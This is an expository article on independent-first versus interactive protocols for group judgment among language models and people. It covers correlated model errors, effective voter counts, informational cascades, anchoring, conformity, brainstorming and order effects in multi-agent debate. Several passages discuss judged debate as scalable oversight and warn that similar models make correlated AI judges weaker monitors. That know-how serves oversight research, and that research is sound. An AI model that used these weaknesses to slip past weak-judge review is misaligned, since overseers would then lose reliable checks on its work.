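# Independent-First and Interactive Protocols in AI Debate and Deliberation

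## What counts as an independent-first protocol

An independent-first protocol is a procedure for group judgment in which every participant answers a question alone before the group shares and discusses answers. In an interactive protocol, participants see one another's contributions from the start, as in most meetings. Psychologists have compared the two in groups of people for decades. AI researchers now face the same choice because they often put one question to several language models and combine the replies. The choice of protocol can affect how often the group is right, how many different arguments it considers, and how strongly its agreement supports the answer.

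### Four procedures for one question

Suppose three models must determine whether a program contains a security flaw. In a separate vote, each model sees only the program and answers yes or no, and the majority decides. In discussion after separate answers, each model first answers in the same way, then reads the other answers and may revise its own before the final count. In open discussion, all three write in a shared transcript from the start. When the models respond in turn, model A answers first, model B reads A's answer before giving its own, and model C reads both before answering.

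An isolated round is a stage in which participants answer without seeing one another's answers or arguments. A separate vote consists only of this round, so it is the natural baseline for the other procedures. In the independent-first protocol proper, discussion follows the isolated round. The round leaves a record of three unaided opinions, so an observer can later check who changed sides and whether the change was for the better. Open discussion leaves no such record. When participants speak in turn, only the first, A, answers alone. If A is wrong and the others defer to it, the vote is 3–0 for a mistake, and the tally looks the same as if all three had reached that answer separately.

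The word "debate" covers two quite different uses of these procedures. In multi-agent debate, several models exchange and revise answers over rounds to reach a more accurate answer, which the group settles by vote or consensus. A common form of it is independent-first, despite the name. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, for example, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer separately in "round 0" and only then showed each copy the other two replies.

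In judged debate, two models argue and a human or a weaker model judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) draws the same distinction and traces judged debate to 2018 work by Irving and colleagues. The purpose of judged debate is scalable oversight, in which people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The debate succeeds if the label is accurate, and developers could then use such labels to train the stronger model. Separation has a narrower meaning here because the critic must see the solution it criticises, but the designer can still choose whether the two sides write their speeches simultaneously or in turn.

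### Three meanings of "independent"

People call opinions independent when those who hold them have not communicated. Statisticians use the word for uncorrelated errors, where knowing that one participant is mistaken doesn't help predict whether another is. In everyday talk about panels, independence sometimes means anonymity, where participants may read one another's views without knowing whose they are.

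An isolated round prevents participants from communicating, but their errors can still be correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes assuming otherwise as a tempting mistake, because votes that never influence each other can still have common causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of sunny weather that makes jurors lenient. If the defendant is guilty and one juror wants to acquit, the sun is more likely to be shining, so a second juror who has never spoken to the first is more likely to make the same error. A misleading witness or a shared textbook works in the same way, with more serious effects.

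Anonymity is separate from independence, because an anonymous answer can still persuade. Batra and colleagues showed models an opposing message and varied only the description of its source. Describing the source as having a strong track record rather than a poor one multiplied the odds that a model would prefer the peer's answer to its own earlier one by about 1.8 to 6.7, depending on the model. Hiding the source would remove that influence but leave the argument in place.

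### What a majority is worth

If three voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the three always err together, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single voter. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty when voters are independent and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right.

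Most real groups fall in between. A standard way to place them is the number of effective independent voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the correlation of correctness between any two of them. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the variance of the vote count to connect n_eff to majority voting. If a right vote counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and each voter has accuracy p, then the share of right votes among independent voters has variance p(1 − p)/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, and n_eff is the number of independent voters whose share of right votes would have the same variance. With r = 0.25, three voters give 3/1.5, or two effective voters, and nine voters give three. At this correlation, n_eff stays below 1/r, or four, however large the panel is.

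The figure measures information and is a poor guide to accuracy. With the three voters still at 70% each and every pairwise correlation still at 0.25, the majority's accuracy depends on how their errors overlap. If they act as a single voter on a random quarter of questions and independently on the rest, the majority is right 76.3% of the time. If their errors come either singly or all three at once, it is right 85.8% of the time, which is better than fully independent voters would do. If their errors come almost always in pairs, two wrong voters often outvote the third, and the majority is right only 57.3% of the time. For this reason, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that n_eff does not predict how well a majority will do. They found that when errors concentrate in a subgroup of voters, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions get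 worse.

Correlation can also keep a panel's error rate above some minimum, however many voters it has. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives this minimum for a model in which each vote depends on a hidden score and the scores are correlated. If each voter is right 70% of the time and the correlation between hidden scores is 0.25, even an infinite panel would be wrong about 15% of the time.

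### What an average is worth

For numerical estimates, the group usually takes an average instead of a vote. The squared error of the average exactly equals the mean squared error of the individuals minus the mean squared distance of their estimates from the average. Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls this identity the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose the true value is 100 and three participants guess 80, 110 and 140. Their average is 110, with a squared error of 100. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, with a mean of 700. The squared distances from the average are 900, 0 and 900, with a mean of 600, and 700 − 600 = 100.

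The identity does not imply that adding spread improves a group's answer, because wilder guesses usually raise the individual errors as well. Agreement does not show improvement either. If the three participants talk and all settle on 110, their mean individual error falls from 700 to 100 and the spread falls to zero, but the group's error does not change.

A second version of the result gives the expected squared error, over many questions, of an average of n estimates. It equals the squared bias, plus 1/n times the average variance, plus (n − 1)/n times the average covariance. Adding participants shrinks the variance term towards zero, but leaves the bias and nearly all of the covariance, which is the part of the error that participants share.

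### Why models that never communicate err together

Copies of one model are the clearest case. Each run draws an answer from the same probability distribution, so if that distribution favours a wrong answer, more draws do not correct it. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this in 2.5 million separate answers that 15 freely downloadable models gave to 529 estimation problems. They split each error into the model's average error on that problem and the single run's deviation from that average. The deviations were practically uncorrelated, so the runs were independent draws in the sense that repeated sampling requires. Yet across problems, the errors of two runs of one model correlated at 0.906, because both included that model's average error on the problem. By the formula, thirty copies are equivalent to 1.10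 independent ones.

Averaging thirty copies cut the error of a single run by a median of 1.7%. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculate that thirty draws with no shared bias on each problem would have cut it by 74–79%. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more random, changed team error by about 1% at most. These models are small by current standards, but repeated runs also added little in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models predicted how individual voters would vote. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Using five runs instead of one made no statistically detectable difference to errors for the worst-represented group.

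Different models also share causes of error. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, analyse the human counterpart, a jury whose members all rely on one body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors does not correct the error. Developers train their models on overlapping portions of the public internet, which may lead the models to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) adds two other possible causes, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture. Hard questions and faulty answer keys also produce shared errors, although Fortuna and Bertalanič audited their key and concluded that mislabelled items were not the main source.

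### How much different models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71, and measures how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On the 71-model leaderboard the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On the 349-model leaderboard it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after controlling for company and, where known, architecture.

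Random choice is a lenient baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one for 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they estimated how strongly each question draws the remaining models to a common wrong answer, and counted only the agreement beyond that. The excess averaged roughly 0.14 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum), so the questions explain only part of the raw agreement. The excess was only 0.09 for the pairs whose written outputs had the fewest textual patterns in common.

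The link with capability is the more worrying finding. Two good models agree often merely because both are usually right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone and treats different wrong answers as disagreement. Across 130 models, mistakes grew more alike as accuracy rose, even though each model was compared only with models from other developers. Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in newer systems. They asked models to pick the better of two responses, and on one common set of 400 pairs the panels came out as follows:

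| Panel | Error correlation | Effective voters | Average member's accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.77 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.88 | 89% | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three strong models come from three different companies, yet together they are equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent voters. They still beat the full panel of eleven, which has the most independent information but includes many weaker models. The 0.56 figure calls for some caution because when models are right 92% of the time, any mislabelled pair makes up a noticeable share of their apparent errors, and they will all be marked wrong on it together.

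In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for simulated independent voters with the same error patterns. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Errors were almost as correlated between models from different families as between models from the same family. The reference answers came from majorities of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed, so some of these errors are arguable. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent voters.

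Polling many models can do worse than asking one good one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations probably overstate the shared mistakes, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and an outcome that nobody could foresee pushes all three errors in the same direction.

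### Equal computation with and without communication

Models share errors before any discussion, so correlated answers afterward do not prove that discussion caused the correlation. Any improvement may also come from extra attempts rather than from discussion. Three agents that each answer once and then revise three times produce twelve answers, nine more than a vote on their first answers uses.

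Batra and colleagues address this with a reflection control, in which the same agents reconsider the same questions for the same number of rounds, with the same instructions, but without seeing the other agents' replies. Any difference between the discussion and control conditions then comes from reading peers' replies, including any resulting loss of independence. Such a control can change whether discussion appears to help. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that three rounds of exchange reduced error by about 2% relative to a single agent, but agents revising alone improved at least as much.

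Matching the number of rounds does not quite match the computation, because a debating agent also processes its peers' text. A stricter test would count everything the models read and write, and would add a third condition that uses the same amount of computation to generate more separate answers for a larger vote. Every condition also has to use the same panel of models. Comparing a debate among five different models with one model revising alone would mix the effect of communication with the effect of having five models.

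## How earlier answers distort later ones

When people answer in turn, copying an earlier answer can be reasonable, because the earlier speaker may know something useful. But a copied answer adds no information, even though it looks like additional support to everyone who answers later. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can lead to what it called an "informational cascade", in which each person does best to follow the earlier answers and ignore their own information. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) reached much the same conclusion with a different model.

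### How a cascade forms

Suppose people choose in turn between two options, A and B, each equally likely to be the right one. Each person has one private signal that points to the right option 70% of the time, and the signals' errors are independent. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them, wants to be right, and reasons correctly.

The first person has only their own signal and follows it, so their choice reveals that signal. If the second person's signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second person has no reason to prefer either option. If we assume that people in this position follow their own signal, the second choice also reveals the second person's signal.

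If both have chosen A, the third person knows of two signals for A, which make the odds (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, in favour of A. A private signal for B would cut those odds to about 2.3 to 1, still in favour of A. The third person therefore chooses A whatever their own signal, so the choice reveals nothing about it. The fourth person can work out that only the first two choices carry information, and so also chooses A, as does everyone after that. If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first.

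The first two people are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. They disagree the remaining 42% of the time, and the process then starts again with the next pair. A cascade eventually forms, and it is wrong with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 15.5%. It usually forms quickly, since the chance that ten people choose without starting one is 0.42⁵, or 1.3%.

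When eleven people choose in turn, the majority of their choices is wrong 15.7% of the time, compared with 7.8% when they vote separately with the same signals. Adding more people barely helps, because the error rate for choosing in turn levels off at 15.5%, only slightly below the 16.3% for five people voting separately.

The agreement also becomes much weaker evidence. If eleven people separately choose A, the odds that A is right are about 11,000 to 1. If they choose A in turn, the odds are only 5.4 to 1, because the last nine would have chosen A whatever their signals.

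A late arrival has good reason to follow the cascade, since followers are right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% for people who rely on a private signal. But the people behind lose the information that an honest report of the late arrival's signal would have given them. Banerjee calls this loss a "herd externality" and illustrates it with 100 diners choosing between two restaurants. General reputation favours restaurant A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine diners have private signals that B is better, but the one diner with a signal for A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels the first, so the second diner goes by reputation and also chooses A. Everyone else follows for the same reason, and all 100 eat at A, although their combined information makes it practically certain that B is better.

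### What makes a cascade more or less harmful

The 15.5% figure depends on how people break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that a person with no reason to prefer either option tosses a coin. Because of the coin toss, the second person sometimes copies the first despite a contrary signal, so two matching choices no longer guarantee two matching signals. A wrong cascade then forms 24.7% of the time, by their formula.

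A slightly better-informed first speaker can also make the group less accurate. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) show that if the first person's signal is even a little more reliable than everyone else's, everyone else defers to it, starting with the second person. In the example above, raising the first person's accuracy from 70% to 71% would raise the error rate of later speakers from about 15.5% to 29%, because they would all rely on the first person's signal. As a remedy, the review cites the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted in inverse order of seniority. Some US Navy courts still do something similar.

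Banerjee's remedy resembles an isolated round. The first n people choose without seeing anyone else's choice, and everyone after them sees all the earlier choices. Banerjee proves that in a large enough population, with a suitable n, the group as a whole does better than if everyone can see earlier choices from the start. In the running example, if the first eleven people answer separately, the twelfth can follow their majority and be right 92.2% of the time. The first eleven are each right only 70% of the time, because they cannot learn from the others. In a committee or a panel of models, this disadvantage mostly disappears, because the members can revise after the isolated round and only the final answer counts.

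The model also assumes that people see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them, which is not true of many discussions. Cascades block learning because that evidence is hidden. If each person could see all the earlier signals, contrary evidence would keep accumulating even while most people chose A, and enough of it would change their behaviour. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare the two cases and show that, with visible signals, a sufficiently long queue almost certainly settles on the right option.

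People can reveal their evidence without describing it if their answers are fine-grained enough. In the example, the third person chooses A whichever signal they receive, but they assign A a probability of about 93% after a signal for A and 70% after a signal for B, so anyone who heard the probability could work out the signal. Banerjee notes that herding disappears in a similar model in which each person gives their best numerical estimate of a quantity, because each estimate reveals the information behind it. Asking for probabilities or reasons should therefore reduce the harm of speaking in turn. This depends on people reporting accurately and on later speakers knowing how much of each report comes from earlier ones, because someone who says "93%" may just be repeating what two others have said.

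### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model using two urns with different mixes of balls. Participants took turns privately seeing one ball drawn from an unknown urn and publicly guessing which urn it was, and they earned money for a correct guess. In the main version, six people guessed, and each ball pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. When the early guesses agreed, people usually went along with them even if their own ball suggested the other urn. But more than a quarter of the people whose ball contradicted an established cascade went against it.

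With only six people, a cascade has little time to break. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran the experiment with sequences of 20 and 40 students. They counted a cascade as unbroken if, after one urn took a two-guess lead, everyone else chose that urn. In theory, practically every sequence should have an unbroken cascade, but only 17 of the 206 sequences of 20 people and 8 of the 116 sequences of 40 did. A typical sequence had several cascades, with a new one forming after the last one broke.

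In 84% of breaks, the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that pointed to the other urn, so later participants could reasonably treat the break as evidence. More than 21% of the wrong cascades that broke were followed by a cascade on the right urn, while fewer than 6% of the right ones were followed by a wrong one. Later cascades were therefore right more often than earlier ones.

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants, who seem to have copied others less than they should have. When the evidence favoured following others over their own signal, they failed to do so more often than not. On average, they went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 would have justified it.

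This threshold fits the pattern that Goeree and colleagues found with signals of different accuracy. After two matching choices that both reveal signals, the odds that a person's contrary signal is wrong are 1.25 to 1 if signals are right five-ninths of the time, 2 to 1 if they are right two-thirds of the time, and 3 to 1 if they are right three-quarters of the time. Unbroken cascades occurred in 5 of 172 sequences at the lowest accuracy, 20 of 150 at the middle one, and 28 of 30 at the highest. The last figure comes from a single session, but it suggests that cascades become more stable as participants become more reliable, which is relevant to groups of experts and of capable models.

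Economists dispute what participants were thinking. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data better than correct probabilistic reasoning. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object that Weizsäcker's test can wrongly classify people as irrational because it uses estimates of signal quality even though the true values are known. Either way, the laboratory results do not support the prediction that the first two answers permanently determine the rest of a sequence. The model is still useful for showing that a unanimous sequence may be weak evidence.

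### Influence from uninformative answers

In an urn experiment, an earlier choice is real evidence. In other experiments, people have also responded to numbers and opinions that should carry no weight.

The classic case is anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls a later judgment toward it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who had seen the number 10, and 45 among those who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated a later version of the task with 36 groups of participants and found large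 effects on all four questions. Their anchors were true statements, for example that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, so part of that effect may reflect sensible inference. That explanation doesn't apply to the wheel of fortune, because its number had no bearing on the question.

The first number someone mentions in a meeting may therefore move the other estimates, even if everyone knows it was a guess. Anonymity would not help, since the number from the wheel influenced people without anyone's reputation behind it.

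In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several people, who were working for Asch, give the same wrong answer. People judging alone made errors less than 1% of the time, but participants facing the unanimous majority gave its wrong answer on about 37% of the trials. About a quarter of them never conformed. When one other person gave the right answer, conformity fell to roughly a quarter of its earlier level. It also fell sharply when participants could write their answers privately. Much of the conformity therefore reflected reluctance to disagree in public. Separate written answers remove the pressure to conform and let a person with a minority view find out that someone else shares it.

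Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied a milder form of influence in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime, and each student estimated every quantity five times. Between rounds, some saw the average of their group's estimates, some saw every estimate, and some saw nothing. Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar estimates and grew more confident, but the group's error did not reliably fall.

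A single vote can have a lasting effect too. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on about 101,000 comments on a social news website. The researchers randomly gave some new comments an up-vote and others a down-vote, and left the rest alone. The added up-vote made the first reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised final ratings by 25% on average. Down-votes had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected them. Since the added votes were random, they carried no information about the comments. However, the experiment cannot show that they made ratings less accurate, because a comment has no correct rating.

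### When seeing other answers helps

Social influence can also improve estimates. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40. Everyone first estimated a quantity alone and then revised twice. In one condition, everyone had the same small number of contacts and saw those contacts' average estimate, and the group's average became more accurate. In another, a single central person was connected to everyone else, and the group moved towards that person's estimate whether it was good or bad.

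The improvement came about because people with more accurate first estimates tended to revise less. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 95, 130 and 150, for an average of 125. If each moves halfway towards the average, the average is still 125. If the person who guessed 95 doesn't move and the other two move halfway, the estimates become 95, 127.5 and 137.5, and the average falls to 120. Influence therefore helps when accurate people revise less than the others and nobody has much more influence than anyone else. A group in which the most senior or most confident person speaks first violates the second condition, as does the network with a central person.

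The Becker and Lorenz experiments differ in their questions, their group sizes and the information participants saw, so neither refutes the other. In both, participants made their first estimates independently, so the organiser could still use the average of those estimates.

### Order effects among language models

Whether the cascade model applies to a chain of language models depends on what information each model has. If three models search different documents and each passes on only "yes" or "no", they are in much the same position as people with private signals. If all three read the same program, they have little private information to lose, and any differences between their answers come from training or randomness in their outputs. Models also usually write out their reasoning, so a later model can check the evidence instead of inferring it from the earlier answer. That should make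 cascades less likely if the later model does check.

Models are susceptible to anchors. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that hints containing a number shifted the models' answers. Asking the models to reason step by step, reflect, or ignore the hint was not enough to remove the effect. Giving them hints from several angles worked better. This supports showing a model several separately produced answers at once rather than a single earlier one.

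Even then, the order of the answers can matter. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, had ten copies of a model answer separately, then read one another's solutions and answer again. The researchers varied only the order of the agents, and with it the order in which their solutions appeared. In a condition called "Truth Last", they put the agents that had the right answer at the end. This raised accuracy by as much as 24.4 percentage points over a fixed order. The results for a set of logical deduction problems, in percent correct, were as follows:

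| Model | Vote on separate answers | Debate, fixed order | Debate, right answers last | Debate, most widely shared answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0 | 41.2 | 64.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2 | 70.4 | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.8 | 76.0 | 89.6 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.4 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

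Truth Last measures the order effect but cannot be used in practice, because it requires knowing before the debate which agents are right. The final column shows the substitute that Zhang and colleagues propose, which puts the answer with the most support among the agents last. Its gains over a fixed order are much smaller than Truth Last's, and for two of the five models it does worse than a vote on the separate answers. When models share errors, the most common first answer may be wrong, and this method then puts it in the most influential position.

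Answers in the last position have an advantage even when they are wrong. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues gave a model 40 correct solutions to a question, followed by incorrect ones. About 20 incorrect solutions were enough to change the outcome half the time, although correct solutions still outnumbered them two to one. This test used only three questions, and the models in the study are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The direction of the effect is still notable because it is the reverse of a cascade, in which the earliest choices matter most since everyone else draws inferences from them. Here the last answers have the most influence, although all ten agents had already answered separately and the order carried no information.

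An isolated round does not protect the later discussion from order effects. A designer can limit these effects by shuffling the answers differently for each reader, so that no single answer comes last for everyone. This prevents a systematic advantage for one agent, such as a critic who always speaks last. However, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between random and fixed orders, so shuffling probably won't make the group more accurate on average.

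*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) had models solve puzzles in which some characters lie and others tell the truth, and varied the order in which the models discussed the characters. The paper calls this "debate order" and reports that it made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict the order effect, because the paper did not vary the order in which the models spoke.

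In Wu and colleagues' study, the three models in each group first assigned a role to every character separately, then took turns arguing about one character at a time. Groups whose first answers had no clear majority were about 8.5 percentage points more accurate in the end than other groups, after adjusting for initial accuracy, puzzle size and other factors. Models that began a round in a wrong majority rarely switched to the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so as little as 3.6% of the time, compared with 34.4% for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wu and colleagues attribute this to majority pressure, but these models had already chosen the wrong answer by themselves, and some may have been unable to solve the puzzle. Separating the two explanations would require a reflection control.

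## Gathering arguments separately before discussion

Most of the tasks so far had one right answer, such as which urn a ball came from. Many groups instead need a list, such as objections to a policy or ways a system could fail. A short, repetitive list that omits the most important item is then a bigger danger than a wrong majority. An isolated round helps because it records what each participant would contribute before hearing the others.

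### The nominal group technique

The best-known procedure of this kind is the nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven described in 1971. A facilitator puts a question to a small group, such as what could go wrong with a plan, and each person silently writes down ideas. The facilitator then goes round the table, writing one idea from each person on a chart, and repeats this until nobody has anything to add. Nobody comments during this step. Next, the group goes through the chart to clarify what each item means. Finally, each person privately ranks the most important items, and the facilitator adds up the rankings.

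Silent writing lets everyone think at the same time. Taking one idea at a time stops the most talkative person from filling the chart. Private ranking reduces the pressure to agree in public that Asch observed. Nobody sees another person's ranking before choosing their own, but the rankings are not independent because everyone has heard the same discussion.

A rare but important point can still rank low. Suppose five people each pick five items and give them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. If only one person realises that an objection is fatal to the plan, it gets at most 5 points, while a minor worry that everyone puts third gets 15. A group looking for serious but unusual objections should keep the whole chart as well as the ranking.

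Psychologists use the term "nominal group" for people who work alone and never meet, whereas the nominal group technique includes a meeting. An experimenter pools the group's ideas and counts duplicates once. The pooled ideas are a baseline for measuring the effect of interaction, much like the separate vote.

### Why people produce fewer ideas together

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block tested this in 1958 by giving the same problems to twelve groups of four men and to 48 men working alone. They randomly sorted the 48 into twelve nominal groups of four and pooled each group's ideas. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups.

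*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this type. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the four ties all involved groups of two. The result is not limited to students, since one of the 18 experiments, reported in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples* (Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad, 1963), used research scientists and advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company. The evidence on quality is weaker. Nominal groups had higher total quality in all six studies that measured it, but total quality grows with the number of ideas, and the studies that measured average quality found no consistent difference.

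Diehl and Stroebe tested the three main explanations for the loss. Group members may leave the work to others, they may fear criticism, or they may lose ideas while waiting to speak, which psychologists call production blocking.

To test whether people contribute less when only the group's output counts, some participants were told they would be assessed individually and others that only their group's combined output would count. Individual assessment raised the output of real groups from about 24 ideas to 32, but it also raised that of nominal groups, whose members worked alone, from 65 to 84, so the gap remained. To test whether fear of criticism holds groups back, some participants were told that judges or fellow students would evaluate their ideas. This reduced the output of people working alone. If fear of criticism were already holding groups back, an added threat should affect them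 less than people working alone. A further experiment found no significant difference of that kind, but with only two groups in each condition, it could easily have missed one.

In the third test, which gave the clearest result, Diehl and Stroebe put the four members of each group in separate rooms, each with a microphone and lights that showed when someone else was talking. When members had to wait until nobody else was speaking, the groups averaged 38 ideas if members could hear one another and 46 if they could not. When members could ignore the lights, the groups averaged 103. For comparison, ordinary groups averaged 56 ideas and nominal groups 106. Each condition had only three groups, so the averages are rough, but waiting clearly reduced output, even for people who heard nobody else's ideas.

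Talk filled only 73% of the ordinary groups' sessions, so the groups did not simply run out of time. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, suggest that the delay disrupts people's ability to think up ideas. They tested this by imposing similar delays on individuals at computer terminals.

In a 1991 meta-analysis, Mullen, Johnson and Salas confirmed the loss but favoured social explanations over waiting. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when participants recorded their ideas on tape instead of writing them down. Stroebe and Diehl criticised the analysis. The effect of group size fits both explanations, because a larger group means both a bigger audience and a longer wait. The experiment with the lights is better evidence about the cause because it changed the waiting directly, while a meta-analysis compares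 studies that differ in many ways. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), a thesis that tested 171 students in groups of three, also found that less blocking led to more ideas and that outside evaluation had no significant effect.

In a 1994 review, Stroebe and Diehl concluded that even the best remedies for blocking, where people have to wait to share their ideas, had only raised group members to the level of people working alone. If waiting were the only obstacle, removing it should also reveal any benefit of hearing other people's ideas.

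### Working alone first, then together

Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. In an earlier study, from 1974, Van de Ven and Delbecq asked 60 groups of seven to list the duties of a student dormitory counsellor. Each group used the nominal group technique, ordinary discussion, or Delphi, in which participants exchange written answers over several rounds without meeting. Groups using the nominal group technique or Delphi produced considerably more ideas than the discussion groups, and members were most satisfied with the nominal group technique. They measured effectiveness by the number of ideas and by satisfaction, so the results do not show whether the ideas were better.

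In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) asked 44 students to invent products for the student market. Each student spent one session working in a team of four for 30 minutes, and another working alone for 10 minutes and then in a group of four for 20. At the end of both sessions, the groups chose their five best ideas. To measure quality, 41 business students rated the commercial value of every idea from 1 to 10, and a separate panel of 88 potential customers used the same scale to rate how likely they were to buy each product.

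Groups that began with separate work produced 28.5 ideas on average, compared with 11.8 for those that worked together throughout. Their average ratings were as follows:

| Ideas rated | Value, alone first | Value, together throughout | Purchase intent, alone first | Purchase intent, together throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 4.79 | 4.52 | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Five highest-rated ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 | 6.20 | 5.30 |
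| Five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 | 4.95 | 4.63 |

The advantage is largest for the best ideas, partly because a longer list is more likely to include an excellent one. If quality followed a bell curve, the best of 12 ideas would average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 28 about 2.0.

However, the groups then wasted most of this advantage. The five ideas they chose were rated about the same as their average idea, and far below their five best. The correlation between a group's own ranking and the outside ratings was below 0.2 in both conditions. Rankings that students made alone, before meeting their group, predicted the outside ratings better than the group rankings did. This supports private ranking and suggests doing it before the discussion as well as after.

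Girotra and colleagues also tested the common claim that people improve ideas by building on one another's. They counted how many features, such as product type and main benefit, each idea shared with the one before it. Consecutive ideas were more similar in the teams, but this similarity did not lead to more or better ideas. The measure compares only consecutive ideas, so it does not rule out benefits from building on ideas raised earlier.

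### Which causes apply to language models

A program can query ten language models at once, so none has to wait its turn, and a model that answers last loses no ideas while the others write. The best-supported cause of the loss in human groups is therefore absent, so the twofold advantage of nominal groups does not indicate how much models would gain from an isolated round.

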